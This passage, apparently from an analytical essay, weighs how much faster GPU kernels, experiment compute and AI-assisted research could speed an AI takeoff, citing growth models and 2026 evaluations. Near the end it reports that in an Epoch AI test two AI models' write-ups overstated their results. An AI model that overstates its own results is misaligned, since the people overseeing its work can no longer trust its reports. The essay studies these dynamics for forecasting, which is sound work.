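Kernels could also help takeoff by shortening the time between one AI system and the next. Ord calls this the generation time and considers it a neglected part of the debate. If each generation improves on the last by a fixed percentage, progress can keep speeding up only while generations keep getting shorter. Once the generation time reaches a minimum, growth becomes exponential, though possibly very fast.

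Training runs take up much of the generation time. Davidson and Houlden model this by requiring training to take half as long whenever the pace of progress doubles. In their typical case, software would otherwise have to double five times before the pace doubles, and developers need a sixth doubling to halve the training time. Faster kernels might provide part of that sixth doubling without any new algorithm, since a speedup of 1.35 times is about 43% of a doubling. But including training time barely changes Davidson and Houlden's forecasts, so shortening training runs with faster kernels probably adds little.

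### How thresholds change the argument

In these growth models, capability rises smoothly with efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues' figure of 6.5 implies that doubling effective compute adds about 4.5 points to the Epoch index. A speedup of 1.35 times for a whole training run would add about 2 points, twice the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8. Google's 1% saving would add less than a tenth of a point.

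An average like this hides how uneven the response can be on a single task. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model's success rate depends on x, its effective compute divided by the amount the task needs:

success rate = 1 / (1 + 1/x⁴)

The table shows what a speedup of 1.25 times does at three starting points.

| Starting compute (x) | Success rate before | Success rate after |
|---|---|---|
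| 0.25 | 0.4% | 0.9% |
| 0.9 | 40% | 62% |
| 4 | 99.6% | 99.8% |

The same speedup makes almost no difference in the first and last cases, but in the middle case it turns a model that usually fails into one that usually succeeds. A researcher who estimated the future return to efficiency from a period when no tasks crossed their thresholds would guess too low, and one who used a period when several did would guess too high.

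The effect on takeoff also depends on which task crosses its threshold. Agents that could work reliably for a week on one research problem would speed up AI research, while longer AI-generated videos would be a new ability but wouldn't speed it up. FlashAttention arguably did, because the agents that now help with AI research need long inputs to work across large bodies of code. A growth model fitted in 2022 to efficiency measured in operations would have given FlashAttention no weight, although it contributed to the feedback loop that such models describe. The model's error would have been hard to measure, because FlashAttention was only one of several causes of long context.

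Ord gives a mathematical reason to be careful with averages. Whether growth runs away depends on the whole future relationship between capability and progress, so strong returns later can outweigh weak returns in an earlier period. Ord also shows that outcomes near the borderline are extremely sensitive to small differences, while the available measurements are rough. An estimate of 9%, when a runaway loop requires 15%, is evidence against such a loop today but weak evidence about what would happen after the next important threshold.

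Even so, thresholds don't show that faster kernels could drive takeoff. For a frontier developer whose compute is growing fivefold a year, a kernel speedup usually brings a threshold forward by days or weeks. It would matter more if compute stopped growing and software progress were slowing. In one of Eth and Davidson's examples, r is 0.7 and successive doublings of software take 30, 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. By the fifth doubling, a speedup of 1.35 times would save about 43 days. That could be important to a company in a race, but it changes when a takeoff would happen and probably not whether it would.

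### Compute for experiments

The strongest objection to a software-only takeoff is that AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. With Davidson and Houlden's median values (λ of 0.6 and β of 0.25), each doubling of software would take about 22% less time than the last if labor were the only input. If experiments counted for half of the research effort and their compute stayed constant, each doubling would take only about 3% less time. If experiments counted for 60%, each doubling would take longer than the last.

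Even that calculation assumes that extra labor can always make up for missing experiments to some degree. If it can't, a fixed supply of chips would eventually stop progress no matter how many AI researchers there were. Cunningham and colleagues cite one study of how well labor can replace experiments, and they report that it was inconclusive.

#### Cheap kernel tests and expensive training runs

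Kernel research mostly avoids this constraint. In *KernelOPT*, Poddar, Prasad and colleagues (2026) at the software company Red Hat built a system of agents and ran it on all 250 problems of the KernelBench benchmark. The whole project took about 115 million tokens from a language model and about 1,100 hours on Nvidia H200 chips, or a little over four hours per problem. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 56 million hours on H100 chips running at half their peak speed, about 50,000 times as many. A researcher who wants to know whether a training method works at full scale may need a run of that size.

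Quick tests can still be misleading. For 126 of their problems, Poddar and colleagues measured the speed of individual kernels as well as the whole program. In 37 of these, at least one kernel became more than 3% faster on its own, but the final program showed no clear gain or was too slow to keep. In one case, a kernel ran 30.75 times as fast in isolation, while the whole program ran slightly slower than before. The kernel and whole-program measurements may use different baselines, and Poddar and colleagues couldn't tell how much each possible cause contributed to the mismatch. Testing the whole program takes longer, but still hours rather than months.

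Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking an answer takes few resources, as in making models run faster, and least where it takes many, as in designing new architectures. The largest early gains would then come in the area with the least room for improvement. They also cite METR's tests on the NanoGPT speedrun, in which agents found the easy improvements quickly and then stalled.

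#### Ways around the constraint

Eth and Davidson offer several replies to the compute objection:

- **Cheaper experiments.** Better software lowers the cost of each experiment, so a fixed number of chips can run more of them.
- **Smaller experiments.** OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute.
- **Better planning.** A large supply of AI labor could find bugs before a run starts, choose experiments more carefully and stop a run as soon as its result is clear.
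- **Different research.** Researchers could put more effort into prompting and tools, which need little compute.

The second reply is weaker if the best methods work only at large scale, as Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with a deliberately extreme formula, in which T is training compute and A is the quality of the algorithms:

capability = min(A, T) × T

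Better algorithms help here only while A is smaller than T. Once A reaches T, capability is T², and further ideas are useless without more compute. They add that researchers may have found methods suited to large runs because compute was growing, and might find methods suited to small runs if their compute were fixed.

Kernel speedups are worth more in this extreme case, where compute limits research. Because a speedup acts like extra compute, making every run 1.35 times as fast would raise capability by a factor of 1.35², or about 1.8. If algorithms were the limit instead, the factor would be 1.35. The more tightly compute constrains research, the less reason we have to ignore kernel speedups, although each chip's maximum speed still limits them. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that OpenAI spent about 90% of its 2024 research compute on work other than final training runs.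 Most of the benefit of faster kernels could therefore go to experiments, where it doesn't appear in the training cost of any released model.

### Evidence from late 2026

The best evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its earlier pace, and METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further speedup over the next year.

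The estimate is uncertain. According to Lorica, it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when models from other developers are included. METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because publishing it could help other AI developers. In its separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

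Doubling the pace of progress is compatible with Cunningham and colleagues' result that the loop isn't self-sustaining. They test whether progress would keep accelerating with a fixed number of people and chips, and Anthropic had more of both each year. METR's finding also concerns tasks with clear answers, where narrow capabilities would show up first. The public evidence doesn't show how much of AI's contribution came from faster kernels and how much from better training methods.

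Kaplan's December 2026 article suggests that kernels were not the main source of the gains. Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years, and that Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. A faster kernel can't make a model better for the same number of operations, so any such improvement must have come from changes to the model, its data or its training. Kernels may still have helped indirectly by letting researchers run more experiments, which fits with Kaplan's description of compute as "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

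Research on changes like these can continue after kernels are as fast as they can get, but the evidence that AI can do it unaided is weaker. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported a test in which AI models tried to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew about the human method, so the test couldn't show whether they would have invented it.

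AI may be improving faster at deciding what to try next. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's comparison of its models with human researchers on decisions that arise in AI research. Claude models released in 2025 did better than the humans 50% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026. Choosing a good next step is easier than inventing a whole method, so this result is compatible with Epoch AI's. If Anthropic's result carries over to longer projects, AI could contribute more to research that has no limit comparable to a chip's peak speed.
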